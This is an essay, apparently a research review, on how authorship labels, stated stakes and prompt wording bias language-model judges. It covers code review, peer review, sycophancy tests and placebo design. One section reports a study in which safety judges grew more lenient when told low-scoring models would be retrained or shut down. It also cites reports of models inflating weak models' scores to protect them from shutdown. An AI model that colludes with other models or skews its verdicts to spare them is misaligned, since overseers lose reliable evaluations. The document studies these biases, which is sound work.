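Code allows a stricter check because running it shows whether it works. In a code-review test, three open models reviewed short Python programs, each with a line naming an AI system as the submitter. The models were Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, both from 2026, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from 2025. Each of the 63 programs had a correct version and a version with one planted bug. The model had to either merge the code (accept it into the project) or test it first. Testing took three minutes and merging a bug wasted two hours, so the model should have merged only if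 it estimated the chance of a bug at below 2.5% (3 minutes out of 120). The outcome was the probability that the model assigned to merging, averaged over the two versions.

The experimenter also used invented names as placebo labels, to measure the effect of naming anyone at all. This comparison considerably changed the interpretation of Qwen's results. The table gives the percentage-point change in the probability of merging, compared with no label. Only the language of the instructions varied.

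| Language | Invented names | "Claude Opus 4.6" | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | +7.7 | +18.9 | 11.2 |
| Polish | −2.1 | +3.1 | 5.2 |
| Chinese | −3.1 | +8.0 | 11.1 |

In English, about two fifths of the apparent advantage of Claude's name came from having any name at all. In Chinese, the comparison with no label understates the advantage, because an invented name made Qwen more cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 is newer than Qwen's training data, so Qwen was probably responding to the word "Claude" and not to information about that model.

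For gpt-oss, every family of names made merging less likely. OpenAI's names had the smallest penalty of any family. Names from Google's Gemma family had the largest, and changed 34 of 126 decisions from merging to testing. But the label with the largest penalty overall, 20 points, was "an external assistant", which has no reputation, so gpt-oss seems to penalize any outside contributor rather than Gemma in particular.

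The three judges also ranked the names differently, though each judge's ranking was fairly stable. The only clear correlations between their rankings were negative, whereas the rankings should have been similar if the judges had all absorbed the same reputations from the internet. However, in the blog-post experiment by Saraf and colleagues, ChatGPT and Claude both picked Claude's posts more often when they saw its name. The two experiments used different judges and tasks, and a model may trust a name for writing but not for code.

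### Famous and obscure scientists

Scientific journals have long shown reviewers who wrote a paper, so the effect of prestige on models can be compared with its effect on people. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) describes a 2022 field experiment by Huber and colleagues with a finance manuscript. When reviewers saw only an unknown author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 23% when they saw only a Nobel laureate's name.

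The laureate's name also affected who agreed to review. According to the news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*, the invitation named the laureate (Smith), a former PhD student with 42 citations (Inoua), or nobody. Of those invited, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. People who agree to review because of a famous name may also judge the paper more kindly, so the researchers focused on 313 of the 821 who accepted. A test of language models avoids this problem because the researcher decides which model reads which version.

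The results for models are more mixed. *When AI reviews science* (2026) reports that two models scored papers 0.25 points higher on average when the label named a prestigious source, and 0.72 points lower when it named an obscure one. The obscure label lowered the scores of 88% of the papers that received it, including papers of the highest quality.

Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, also found that low status affected scores more often than high status. They had Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024, score abstracts from five fields on ten criteria, first alone and then with an impressive invented CV, an unimpressive one, or a famous researcher's name. Unimpressive CVs changed the scores most often and impressive ones least often. The smallest model, Llama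 3 8B, was generally the least affected, perhaps because it holds less information about authors and institutions, though four models are too few to establish a trend.

Sajeva and Merialdo's selection of abstracts may exaggerate these effects. Many abstracts already had top marks and couldn't score higher, so for the detailed results the researchers looked for bonuses in the lowest-scoring tenth and penalties in the highest-scoring tenth. Identical prompts returned identical scores, but any added paragraph can raise or lower a score slightly, so regression to the mean could produce some of these bonuses and penalties even if the CVs contained no signs of prestige. Adding an equally long but uninformative CV to the same abstracts would show how much of the change comes from this.

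Other research found little or no effect. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, the authors' identities hardly changed the scores Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large gave, or how often they noticed errors in flawed manuscripts. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* finds that the authors' standing doesn't explain the information in a model's scores for real finance papers. This is weaker evidence, because nobody changed the names on those papers, and good papers may come from well-known authors.

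Howell and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o-mini was more likely to reject the same papers when the listed authors came from less prestigious universities. These results are hard to compare with the 42-point gap among human reviewers, because that gap comes from a single paper and an extreme contrast between authors. A proper comparison would need to give people and models the same manuscript under the same names.

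### Why do the results differ?

Models favoured the human label over the AI label for literary passages, fairy tales and search results, and three of the four judges slightly favoured it for opinions. None of the labels in the code test named a human, so its results don't contradict these findings.

The label's effect ranges from 25.8 percentage points in the Queneau study to less than one point out of 100 for opinions. Choosing between two similar passages can magnify a small preference, while most opinion ratings were already close to the maximum and had little room to rise. The subject probably matters too. People often say that machines can't be truly creative, and a model trained on their writing may have learned to mark down a story labeled as an AI's more than an opinion on vaccination. A researcher could separate these explanations by having the same judges score the Queneau passages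 one at a time.

Nationality had no consistent effect. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, judged Chinese authors most harshly. Qwen, also Chinese, favoured American names over Chinese ones by 2.7 points when instructed in English, but favoured Chinese names by 3.9 points when instructed in Chinese. Neither result supports the idea that models simply favour authors from their own country. Nationality can be evidence of what someone thinks about Taiwan, but it is little evidence of whether their code contains a bug, so an effect found with one kind of text may not appear with another.

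The results conflict most on prestige, with experiments finding either clear penalties for obscure authors or no detectable effect. These experiments used different models and different labels. Earlier audits of hiring decisions found that models can differ even in the direction of their bias. A full CV, or a statement that a paper comes from an obscure source, also draws more attention to status than a name and affiliation on the first page. Testing each model on the same papers, once with each kind of label, would show whether the model or the wording explains the conflict.

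## Do the consequences of a verdict change the verdict?

A judge that ignores the author's name may still respond to the stakes, meaning the stated consequences of its verdict. A researcher can test this separately by changing only a sentence about the consequences and keeping the text and claimed author the same.

The consequences can fall on different parties:

- **The user:** "I'll lose my job if this report fails."
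- **The author, if that is someone else:** "She gets the grant if this scores above 7."
- **A third party:** "Nurses will follow this leaflet when they give the drug."
- **The model being judged, if a model wrote the text:** "Models with low scores will be shut down."

The user's job and the nurses give the judge different reasons to change its verdict. A flattering judge would respond mainly to the user's job. The nurses are a reason to be stricter, because patients suffer if the judge misses an error. A sentence like "My patients will rely on this leaflet" combines both reasons, and their effects could cancel out.

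The low-stakes and high-stakes sentences should differ only in the stakes. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) kept the document the same and had a language model write a pair of task sentences for each topic, with instructions to vary the stakes but not the style. It also helps to describe what the verdict decides rather than what the text is for, because a sentence like "This is my final version for the journal" raises the stakes but also suggests a more polished text.

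### When stakes should matter

A judge can have a good reason to change a yes-or-no verdict when the stakes change. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the amount of evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be (quoted in *Inductive Risk*).

Suppose a judge has to mark answers as safe or unsafe, and p is its estimate of the chance that an answer is harmful. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the judge should mark the answer unsafe when

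p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the judge should fail any answer with more than a 20% chance of being harmful. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. An answer with a 15% chance of being harmful should therefore pass in the first case and fail in the second, even though the judge's estimate is the same in both.

The same reasoning doesn't justify changing a score that is supposed to measure quality, because an essay worth 6 out of 10 is still worth 6 when a scholarship depends on it. Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner that a scientist's task is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's defenders have failed to refute this objection. Even if Jeffrey is wrong about scientists, a judge can report the 15% and leave the decision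 to someone else.

### A bonus for the person being rated

People tend to give higher ratings when the ratings have consequences. Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, pooled 22 experiments and found that performance ratings used for decisions such as pay and promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than those used for research or staff development. The gap was 0.41 standard deviations in field studies and 0.09 in laboratory studies, so invented stakes may have less effect than real ones, though only six of the studies took place in laboratories.

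Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, compared human raters with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Online workers had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Each rater saw how many of the ten images on one page a worker had got right, along with the average for all workers, and estimated the percentage the worker had got right across all 100 images. Some human raters also learned that the worker would receive one dollar plus up to two dollars more, depending on the rating. For the same page result, these raters gave ratings 9.7 points higher on a 100-point scale. Adding the same information to GPT-5-mini's prompt lowered its ratings by 0.05 points.

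This is good evidence that GPT-5-mini can ignore a worker's pay when the task has a nearly calculable answer, but judging an essay leaves much more room for generosity. In this task, the model's ratings almost exactly followed a formula, about 20 plus 0.525 times the percentage correct on the page. A worker who got three out of ten images right was rated about 36, with or without the bonus.

### When low scores could shut a model down

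In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stakes for the model being judged change the verdict. They collected 1,520 responses of four kinds: good answers, borderline answers with subtle flaws or harms, refusals, and plainly harmful answers. The questions came from HarmBench and WildGuard, which test models' safety, and from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions. Three open models marked every response as safe or unsafe: Qwen2.5-72B (2024), DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (2025).

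Each judge saw each response under four conditions. In the baseline, the system prompt described the judge only as a helpful AI assistant. Each of the other three prompts added one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently decommissioned, or high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users. The three judges gave 18,240 verdicts in total.

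The largest shift on the two safety collections occurred when DeepSeek-R1 judged HarmBench's borderline answers. It marked 33.1% of them unsafe in the baseline and 23.3% when high scores led to deployment, a drop of 9.8 percentage points. The warning about retraining lowered the rate to 26.0%, and the one about decommissioning lowered it to 30.8%.

Most other shifts were smaller. The table shows the change from the baseline in the percentage of responses marked unsafe, so a negative number means more leniency. The figures are averages of the published results over the three judges, with each kind of response weighted equally.

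| Added text | HarmBench, borderline | HarmBench, all four kinds | WildGuard, borderline | WildGuard, all four kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low scores: retraining | −6.4 | −3.2 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| Low scores: decommissioning | −4.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 | −0.7 |
| High scores: deployment | −7.0 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

On average, the threat of decommissioning had a smaller effect than the threat of retraining. Gupta and colleagues had expected the opposite, because decommissioning is irreversible.

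More leniency can also reduce errors. On HarmBench, all three added texts cut the share of good answers that Qwen wrongly marked unsafe from 10% to 7.3%. But two of the texts cut the share of plainly harmful answers it marked unsafe from 96% to 92%. On MT-Bench, all three judges became stricter about refusals. DeepSeek-V3 marked 55% of refusals unsafe in the baseline and 66.3% after the warning about decommissioning. Calling a refusal to answer an ordinary question unsafe is odd, so the added text may have changed how the judges interpreted "unsafe".

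### The consequence or the extra text?

The experiment had no placebo sentence, so it can't show that the consequences caused the shifts. Each added text began with the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and announced an evaluation before it mentioned any consequence, and either the heading or the announcement could have contributed. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), irrelevant placebo labels alone changed many judges' choices. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports that exam-like wording made OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b hedge more and reason at greater length. A suitable placebo would keep the heading and the announcement but replace the consequence with a dull detail, such as that the results will be archived.

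The deployment condition makes this worry more serious. A reasonably cautious judge would be more lenient after a warning about retraining or decommissioning, because a false alarm could cause a good model to be retrained or shut down. The same judge would be stricter before a deployment to millions of users, because a miss could hurt many people. On HarmBench, however, the judges became more lenient in all three conditions, as they might if any added text made them more lenient.

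Favouritism towards the judged model would also explain the pattern, since a high score helps that model every time. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes eight newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, protecting other models. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), this included inflating weak models' scores to save them from shutdown. To test for favouritism, a researcher could tell the judge that models with high scores will be retired because their work is finished. A judge that favours the model should then become stricter, while a judge that responds to any extra text should stay lenient.

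### How strong is the evidence of leniency?

Gupta and colleagues support their conclusion with a sign test, which calculates how often results would lean so heavily in one direction if each were equally likely to go either way. They count 72 results on HarmBench and WildGuard, one for each combination of judge, collection, kind of response and added text. They report that 58 showed either leniency or no change, which would happen by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

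Counting "no change" as leniency is a mistake. The detailed results show 46 shifts towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 of zero, so even counting the zeros as lenient gives 56, not 58. Six of the zeros come from Qwen's verdicts on refusals. Qwen marked no refusals unsafe in the baseline, so it could not have become more lenient. Without the zeros, 46 of the 62 shifts are towards leniency, which is still very unlikely to be chance if the results are independent.

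But the comparisons aren't independent, because each set of three added texts shares a baseline. If a judge marked unusually many responses unsafe in the baseline run, all three comparisons would look lenient. Averaging the three results for each baseline leaves 24 averages, of which 17 are lenient, five are strict and two are zero. Leaving out the zeros, chance would produce at least 17 lenient averages out of 22 about 0.8% of the time. This figure still slightly overstates the evidence, because all three judges read the same responses.

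The averages also differ between the two collections. On HarmBench, 11 are lenient and none are strict, while on WildGuard six are lenient and five are strict.

So there is good evidence that the added texts made these judges more lenient on HarmBench, especially about borderline answers, where all nine comparisons showed more leniency. There is little evidence of a general tendency towards leniency, and none that isolates the stated consequences as the cause.

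A reanalysis of the individual verdicts could give a better estimate of the uncertainty. The researcher would repeatedly draw a random sample of responses, keeping all 12 verdicts on each response together, and recalculate the average shift each time. This accounts for the shared baseline and the shared texts. Comparing the added texts with one another would also help, because all three contain a heading and an announcement. Adding the missing placebo would require a new run, with 4,560 more verdicts.

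### A bet with a friend

Praising a user's essay usually harms nobody else. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) designed a test in which siding with the user harms a third party. The user describes a bet with a friend, such as one on whether Everest or Kilimanjaro is taller, and asks who wins. The model has to answer "You" or "Friend", so one of them must lose.

The researchers took 100 factual questions, each with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. They wrote four versions of a bet on each question, varying who gave the right answer and whom the prompt mentioned last, and ran each version 50 times. An unbiased model would pick the user half the time, even if it made mistakes, because it would make them equally often whether or not the user was right.

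They tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, and two from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. (The paper lists Gemini 2.5 Pro in its abstract but 2.5 Flash in its methods.) The table averages results across the four models.

| Model | Correct when the user is right | Correct when the friend is right | Picks the user, mentioned first | Picks the user, mentioned last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
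| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 82.8% | 96.6% | 41.8% | 44.4% |
| Mistral Large | 84.6% | 94.0% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 78.8% | 51.2% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.0% | 81.8% | 50.8% | 61.5% |

Gemini and GPT-4o favoured the user, while Claude and Mistral favoured the friend. All four picked the user more often when the prompt mentioned the user last. Gemini would have appeared almost perfectly fair if the prompt had always mentioned the user first, but would have shown a bias of more than 11 points if it had always mentioned the user last.

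Ben Natan and Tsur conclude that the two biases amplify each other, but the figures fit just as well if the biases simply add. If Gemini favours the user by 6.1 points and whoever comes last by 5.4, it should pick the user about 61.5% of the time in one order and 50.7% in the other, which matches the table. But with only two orders, some pair of additive biases will always fit. The researchers also ran bets between two of the user's friends, in which Gemini and Mistral significantly favoured the second friend and GPT-4o and Claude did not. Comparing the size of the order effect in the two kinds of bet would better test whether the biases amplify each other.

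The researchers then removed the bet and had the user ask either "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" about a single answer. All four models now leaned towards the user, including Claude and Mistral, which had leaned against the user when there was a bet. One of the four leaned by an amount within the margin of error. Ben Natan and Tsur suggest that Claude and Mistral overcompensate when flattering the user would harm someone else, and call this "moral remorse".

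What the friend stands to lose may be the reason, but the question changed too. In the bet, the model compares two answers and picks a person. Without it, the model says yes or no to one answer. To vary only the stakes, a researcher could keep the bet and state that the loser pays either nothing or a month's rent. If the model leans further against the user as the sum grows, the friend's potential loss is probably the cause. More questions would also help, because the significance tests treat 20,000 prompts per model as independent when they are repetitions of the same 100 questions, with the models' randomness set to its minimum.

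### Varying the author and the stakes together

A two-by-two design can show whether a judge favours the user more when the user has more to gain. Each request includes either "I wrote this essay" or "A colleague wrote this essay", followed by either "The score decides where the essay goes in my files" or "The score decides whether the author gets a scholarship". The low-stakes sentence serves as a placebo, so that every version mentions something the score decides.

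Here are invented average scores out of 10 for the same set of essays:

| Author | Low stakes | High stakes | Effect of higher stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | 6.8 | 7.4 | +0.6 |
| Colleague | 6.2 | 6.3 | +0.1 |
| Author effect (user − colleague) | 0.6 | 1.1 | +0.5 |

The author effect is 6.8 − 6.2 = 0.6 at low stakes and 7.4 − 6.3 = 1.1 at high stakes. The interaction is the difference between them, 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5. Subtracting the effects of higher stakes gives the same answer, 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

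Sycophancy that grows with the user's interest in the result predicts a positive interaction, as in this example. Reasonable caution predicts an interaction of about zero, because it should shift both scores by about the same amount. A judge that is trying to avoid giving a scholarship to someone who doesn't deserve it should become stricter with both authors, and one that is trying to avoid wrongly denying a scholarship should become more lenient with both. Sympathy for anyone with a scholarship at stake would also raise both scores equally.

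The interaction shows only whether sycophancy changes with the stakes, so a sycophantic judge can still have an interaction of zero. This would happen if the judge scored the user's essays 0.6 points higher at both levels of stakes. Researchers should therefore also report the author effect at each level.

Caution could even produce a negative interaction if the labels indicate skill, as "a professor" and "a student" do. If the judge reads more carefully when the stakes are high, the justified gap between professor and student shrinks.

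The scholarship in the example goes to the author, so the user gains only in the versions where the user wrote the essay. The judge may therefore be responding either to the user's pride in the work or to the user's interest in a high score. Another pair of requests can separate these explanations. Both attribute the essay to the colleague, but one says the score decides where the user files the essay, and the other says it decides whether the user gets a bonus. If the score is about 0.6 higher when the user's bonus depends on it, the judge is serving the user's interests even when the user isn't the author.

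If the judge gives a pass or fail instead of a score, the interaction is harder to interpret. Suppose caution raises the pass mark from 6 to 7 for both authors. If most of the user's essays score above 8 and most of the colleague's score between 6 and 7, the colleague's pass rate will fall much further than the user's, even though the judge has treated both authors alike. Scores near the top or bottom of a rating scale can create a similar false interaction.

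## What else changes when the label changes?

Changing one phrase in a prompt rarely changes only one of the judge's inferences. If a user says that a student wrote an essay, the judge may infer less skill, a different purpose and a wish for gentle feedback, and each of these could change the score. The label caused the change in score, but perhaps not through the attribute the researcher meant to test.

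### What a name tells an employer

Researchers running audit studies of hiring met this problem first. They use names like Lakisha and Jamal to signal race, but names also carry information about the family that chose them. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) sorted first names using New York state birth records, which list the mother's race and education, then asked 7,881 Americans which race they associated with a series of these names. Respondents recognised black names as black 91.8% of the time when the names came from the quarter with the least educated mothers, and 59.5% when they came from the quarter with the most educated.

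About 92% of the children named either DaQuan or Jabari had black mothers, but only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had been to college, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari. A researcher who picks the names that signal race most clearly will therefore tend to pick names that also suggest a less educated family. Respondents also recognised the black first names as black more often with a surname common among black Americans (82.5%) than with one common among white Americans (66.5%). Gaddis found 89 audits that had used names to signal race, and fewer than one in five had checked how people perceived the names.

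Later surveys measured these other signals. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans expect people with typically black names to have less education and lower incomes. Respondents placed people with black names in a lower social class even when the survey stated the person's degree, though the gap was much smaller for Ivy League degrees. Johfre tested 228 names and found that most of them strongly signal age, and that older-sounding names are more likely to seem white. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) reports ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal traits. The ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender.

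What a name suggests about a person may affect how others treat them. Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, wrote to American state legislators under different names. The legislators' reply rate was related to the social status a name suggested, even among names of the same race.

### Information equivalence

*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) gives a general condition for avoiding this problem. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if they lead to the same beliefs about every relevant background feature. In an authorship test, the two labels may change what the judge infers about the attribute under test, but not about anything else that affects the score. Assigning labels at random does not guarantee this, because the judge draws its inferences after it sees the label.

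Dafoe and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 3,080 Americans, who read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. Half read that the country was a democracy and half that it was not. The researchers also asked what participants believed about ten background features of the country, such as its wealth, main religion and trade with the United States, mostly as of ten years earlier. The two groups' beliefs differed on all ten, in the ways that real democracies tend to differ from other countries. So if people were less willing to attack the democracy, it may partly have been because they assumed it was richer, more likely to be Christian and a bigger trading partner of the United States.

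The researchers then compared three remedies. Asking people to think of the country in the abstract did nothing. Stating its alliances and trade reduced the differences in beliefs about those facts and closely related ones, but not in beliefs about religion or oil. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided whether the country was a democracy. A gunman shot at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president died and a military coup followed, and in the other both the president and the democracy survived. Where the bullet landed had little to do with the country's religion or trade, and most of the differences shrank.

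Language models also fill in what a prompt leaves out. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model read that a product cost $8 instead of $5 and assumed that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too. In *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), Lin, Yun and colleagues had models play the users of different AI agents. A user described as a "30-year-old man" may become a serious athlete when a health coach uses technical terms, and someone less active when the coach speaks generally. To detect such drift, the researchers asked about traits that a conversation can't change, such as race, and found that the answers shifted in several major model families. These models were playing users, not judging texts, but a judge that sees only a label and an essay must also infer many details about the author.

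### What an authorship label implies

Here are some beliefs that two common labels could prompt. The effects are guesses that a researcher would have to test.

| Label | What the judge may also assume | Likely effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "My student wrote this" | The author has less skill | Lower |
| | The essay should be compared with other students' essays | Higher |
| | The user wants feedback that encourages the student | Higher |
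| "An AI wrote this" | The text took little effort | Lower |
| | Some facts or references may be invented | Lower |
| | The user is checking the AI's work and wants every fault | Lower |

The assumptions about the student pull in different directions, so a label effect near zero could hide two large effects that cancel out.

Whether these extra beliefs are a problem depends on the question. A writer deciding whether to admit to using AI wants to know the total effect, because the admission will prompt the same inferences about effort and references in real life. A researcher who wants to show that a judge is prejudiced against AI authors has to separate the prejudice from a reasonable worry about invented references.

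One way is to add "I have checked every reference" to both versions. Like stating a country's alliances, this controls only the assumption it addresses, so assumed effort can still differ between the versions. It also draws attention to the references, which may then count for more. Lin and colleagues found that adding background details relevant to the experiment reduced the drift, but less relevant details helped inconsistently and sometimes increased it.

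The researcher can also check what the judge infers. In a separate call, the judge sees the same label and text but answers questions instead of giving a score, such as how experienced the author is, how long the text took to write, and what the user wants the score for. If the answers differ between the labels, the labels are not information equivalent. Matching answers are reassuring only if the questions cover beliefs that could plausibly affect the score, and even then they may not reveal what influenced the judge's scoring.

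Part of this work has already been done for personal names. *Validated Names Selection*, a database by Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), contains people's ratings of 600 names for race, citizenship, income and education. A language model may associate different things with the same name, so it makes sense to ask the judge model the same questions.

### Labels that don't fit the text

Suppose a researcher labels a polished legal essay as the work of a twelve-year-old. The model may treat the essay as copied and lower the score, or treat it as impressive for a child and raise the score. In either case, the score changes because the author and text don't match, so the result is weak evidence of how the model treats twelve-year-olds in general.

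Less obvious mismatches are easy to create by accident. An essay that mentions "my thirty years as a nurse" can't plausibly come from a student or an AI. A new author's name on a well-known text isn't plausible if the judge model has memorized the real one, as GPT-4o-mini had for six of the ten papers in the experiment by Howell and colleagues. DeepSeek gave a score of 0 to a defence of Taiwan's independence when it was labelled as the work of a Chinese author, which also looks like a reaction to a mismatch.

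Adding details to a label to fix other problems can make it less believable. The more features a scenario specifies, the more likely it is to describe something that doesn't exist, which Dafoe and colleagues call the plausibility constraint. For example, "An AI wrote this over three months" gives the AI as much writing time as a human author, but few readers would believe it.

The remedy is to choose texts that are plausible under every label. The researcher can show the judge each text without a label, ask how likely it is that a student, an expert or an AI wrote it, and keep the texts for which all three are reasonably likely. If the labels are "student" and "expert", this leaves few terrible or brilliant texts, so the result applies mainly to texts of middling quality. To cover the extremes as well, the researcher can keep the rejected texts as a separate group. A label effect that appears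 only in that group probably comes from the mismatch between text and label.

### Any added words can move a score

Some confounds have nothing to do with what the label means. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, but rewording a single sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%, so most of the changes may have had little to do with gender.

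Yang and colleagues then revisited a published study of medical advice, using Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, both from 2024. They compared each edit with a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the text. In only 5 of 120 tests did the edit have a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase, and all five involved adding expressive language, such as exclamations, to the 8B model's prompts. Matching the amount of change is important because paraphrasing more of the text can change more answers. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whether a patient could manage at home, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of its answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%.

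Random changes affect an average label effect less than a count of changed answers, because they go both ways and largely cancel over many texts. If the added sentence pushes every text's judgment in the same direction, though, that effect remains in the average. Comparing with paraphrases can still reveal some real biases. Qwen3-32B, from 2025, had to say whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, but making the person female consistently lowered the odds the model gave to "professor", by about 40%.

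A placebo label, such as "I opened this today" in place of "I wrote this today", can measure the push. When a researcher compares a labelled text with the blind condition,

labelled score − blind score = effect of adding any such sentence + effect of this label's meaning,

and the placebo estimates the first part, as the invented names did in the code-review test.

Several placebos are better than one, because any single placebo may have its own effect. If five placebo sentences change the average score by between −0.2 and +0.2 points, a 0.15-point change from a label is not unusual, but a 0.6-point change probably is.

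### Repeated words and the order of the prompt

The LessWrong post that warned about added text also measured its effect on Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, using multiple-choice science questions. These are the model's accuracies:

| Text added before the question | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75% |
| "I think the answer is", followed by an answer | 40.7% |
| "I think the answer is", left unfinished | 74.2% |
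| An unrelated passage that happens to contain "Answer A" or another option | 56.3% |
| The same kind of passage with a neutral word in place of the option | 68.3% |

The unfinished sentence had little effect, so the extra words alone don't explain the 34-point drop. Repeating an answer option explains more of it. One passage mentioned a shop called Answer A, which is no reason to choose A, yet mentioning an option this way led to a 12-point drop compared with the neutral passages. The post subtracts both effects and attributes the remaining 22 points or so to sycophancy. This estimate is rough because repeating an answer in an opinion may not have the same effect as repeating it in a shop's name.

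In an authorship test, a label may affect the verdict simply because it contains a word that also appears in the possible verdicts. For example, "A nine-year-old wrote this" mentions nine just before the model chooses a score from one to ten.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) show in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that such a confound can reverse a result. They audited SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often models give in to a user's objection. SycEval had reported that models give in more often when the objection comes before their answer than after it. But in the two weaker forms of the objection, only the early version named an alternative answer. The audit added the missing version, a late objection that also names an answer. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, had seemed to give in 31.4 percentage points more often to early objections. The added version showed that naming an answer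 raised the rate by 45.7 points, while coming early lowered it by 14.3. The effect of timing reversed in three of the five tests, all on small open models.

The same audit found that the position of an instruction can affect how often a model gives in to an objection. On the same 36 questions, moving a formatting instruction from the objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B, from 2025, 7.8 points less often. The instruction's wording also changed slightly, so position may not fully explain the difference. In an authorship test, it is safer to put both labels in the same place, then repeat the test with both in another place, such as after the text. A filename or a different way of uploading the text can also add unintended cues.

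Using several wordings for each label helps separate the label's effect from the effect of any one phrase. Suppose "I wrote this" raises scores by 0.9 points compared with "A colleague wrote this", but three other pairs of phrases with the same meaning give effects of 0.1, 0.0 and 0.2. The average is 0.3, but the judge is mostly responding to one phrase. *SyPS* (2026) includes a small check of this kind. An instruction against sycophancy changed the measured score by −0.196 in its original wording and by an average of −0.182 in two paraphrases. On another set of prompts, the changes were −0.042 and −0.029. The original wording and the paraphrase average agree in direction on both sets, but the average could hide a disagreement between the two paraphrases.

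### When the texts themselves are faulty

A test can also go wrong before the judge sees a label. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a false result that survived almost every check. Each judge was supposed to see a correct and an incorrect answer about a text and pick the correct one. A DeepSeek model wrote the Turkish answers, while the English answers came from an existing collection. GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, scored about 64% in Turkish and 96% in English.

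The gap first appeared with 50 pairs of answers and remained with 500. Ballı proposed an explanation based on how little Turkish the model had probably seen in training. A further experiment replaced DeepSeek's Turkish answers with Gemini's, and GLM's score rose from 61% to 100%. This seemed to show that GLM had particular trouble with DeepSeek's writing.

Ballı then read some of the answers and found a fault in the program that ran the experiment. It limited replies to five tokens (words or pieces of words), which was enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B" but cut DeepSeek's incorrect answers to about two words. Of these, 81% were the start of a pleasantry such as "Of course", 12% repeated the correct answer, and the rest were other fragments. Gemini's answers had come through a different part of the program, which didn't have the limit. Once Ballı removed the fault, GLM scored 100% on DeepSeek's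 answers too.

Replication didn't help, because every run used the same broken texts. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 generated texts from each condition before calculating anything, and reporting their lengths. If a fraction p of the texts is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen texts include at least one faulty one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 30% faulty, 13 texts give a 99% chance. With 10% faulty, it takes 44.

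Truncation can't by itself create a label effect in a simple paired test, because the essay is cut short under both labels. It can still distort comparisons between groups of texts, for instance if only the flawed proofs or only one model's essays were cut short. With a paired test, a program can also delete the label from both prompts and confirm that the remaining text is identical, character for character, a check that Ballı's design did not allow.

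### Repairing a pair of prompts

Here is a flawed pair for testing whether a judge flatters the user:

> I wrote this essay and worked really hard on it. Could you please score it out of 10?

> My student wrote this essay. Score it out of 10.

The first prompt is longer and more polite, and it mentions effort. The second implies a less skilled author and perhaps a lower standard. If the user's essay scores higher, flattery is one of several possible reasons.

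A repaired pair could read:

> Another trainee and I each wrote an essay on this topic, and I tossed a coin to decide which to send. This one is mine. Score its argument from 1 to 10. Only I will see the score.

> Another trainee and I each wrote an essay on this topic, and I tossed a coin to decide which to send. This one is theirs. Score its argument from 1 to 10. Only I will see the score.

The two versions differ by only one word. Both authors are trainees, so their skill is similar, and the score has the same purpose in both versions. The coin toss explains why the user sent this essay. Without it, the judge might infer that the user sent their own essay out of pride, or the other trainee's because something was wrong with it. A placebo version can replace the second sentence with "This one was heads."

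The judge may still treat "mine" as a sign that the user wants kindness. The researcher should leave that difference in, because the test is meant to detect scores raised for that reason.

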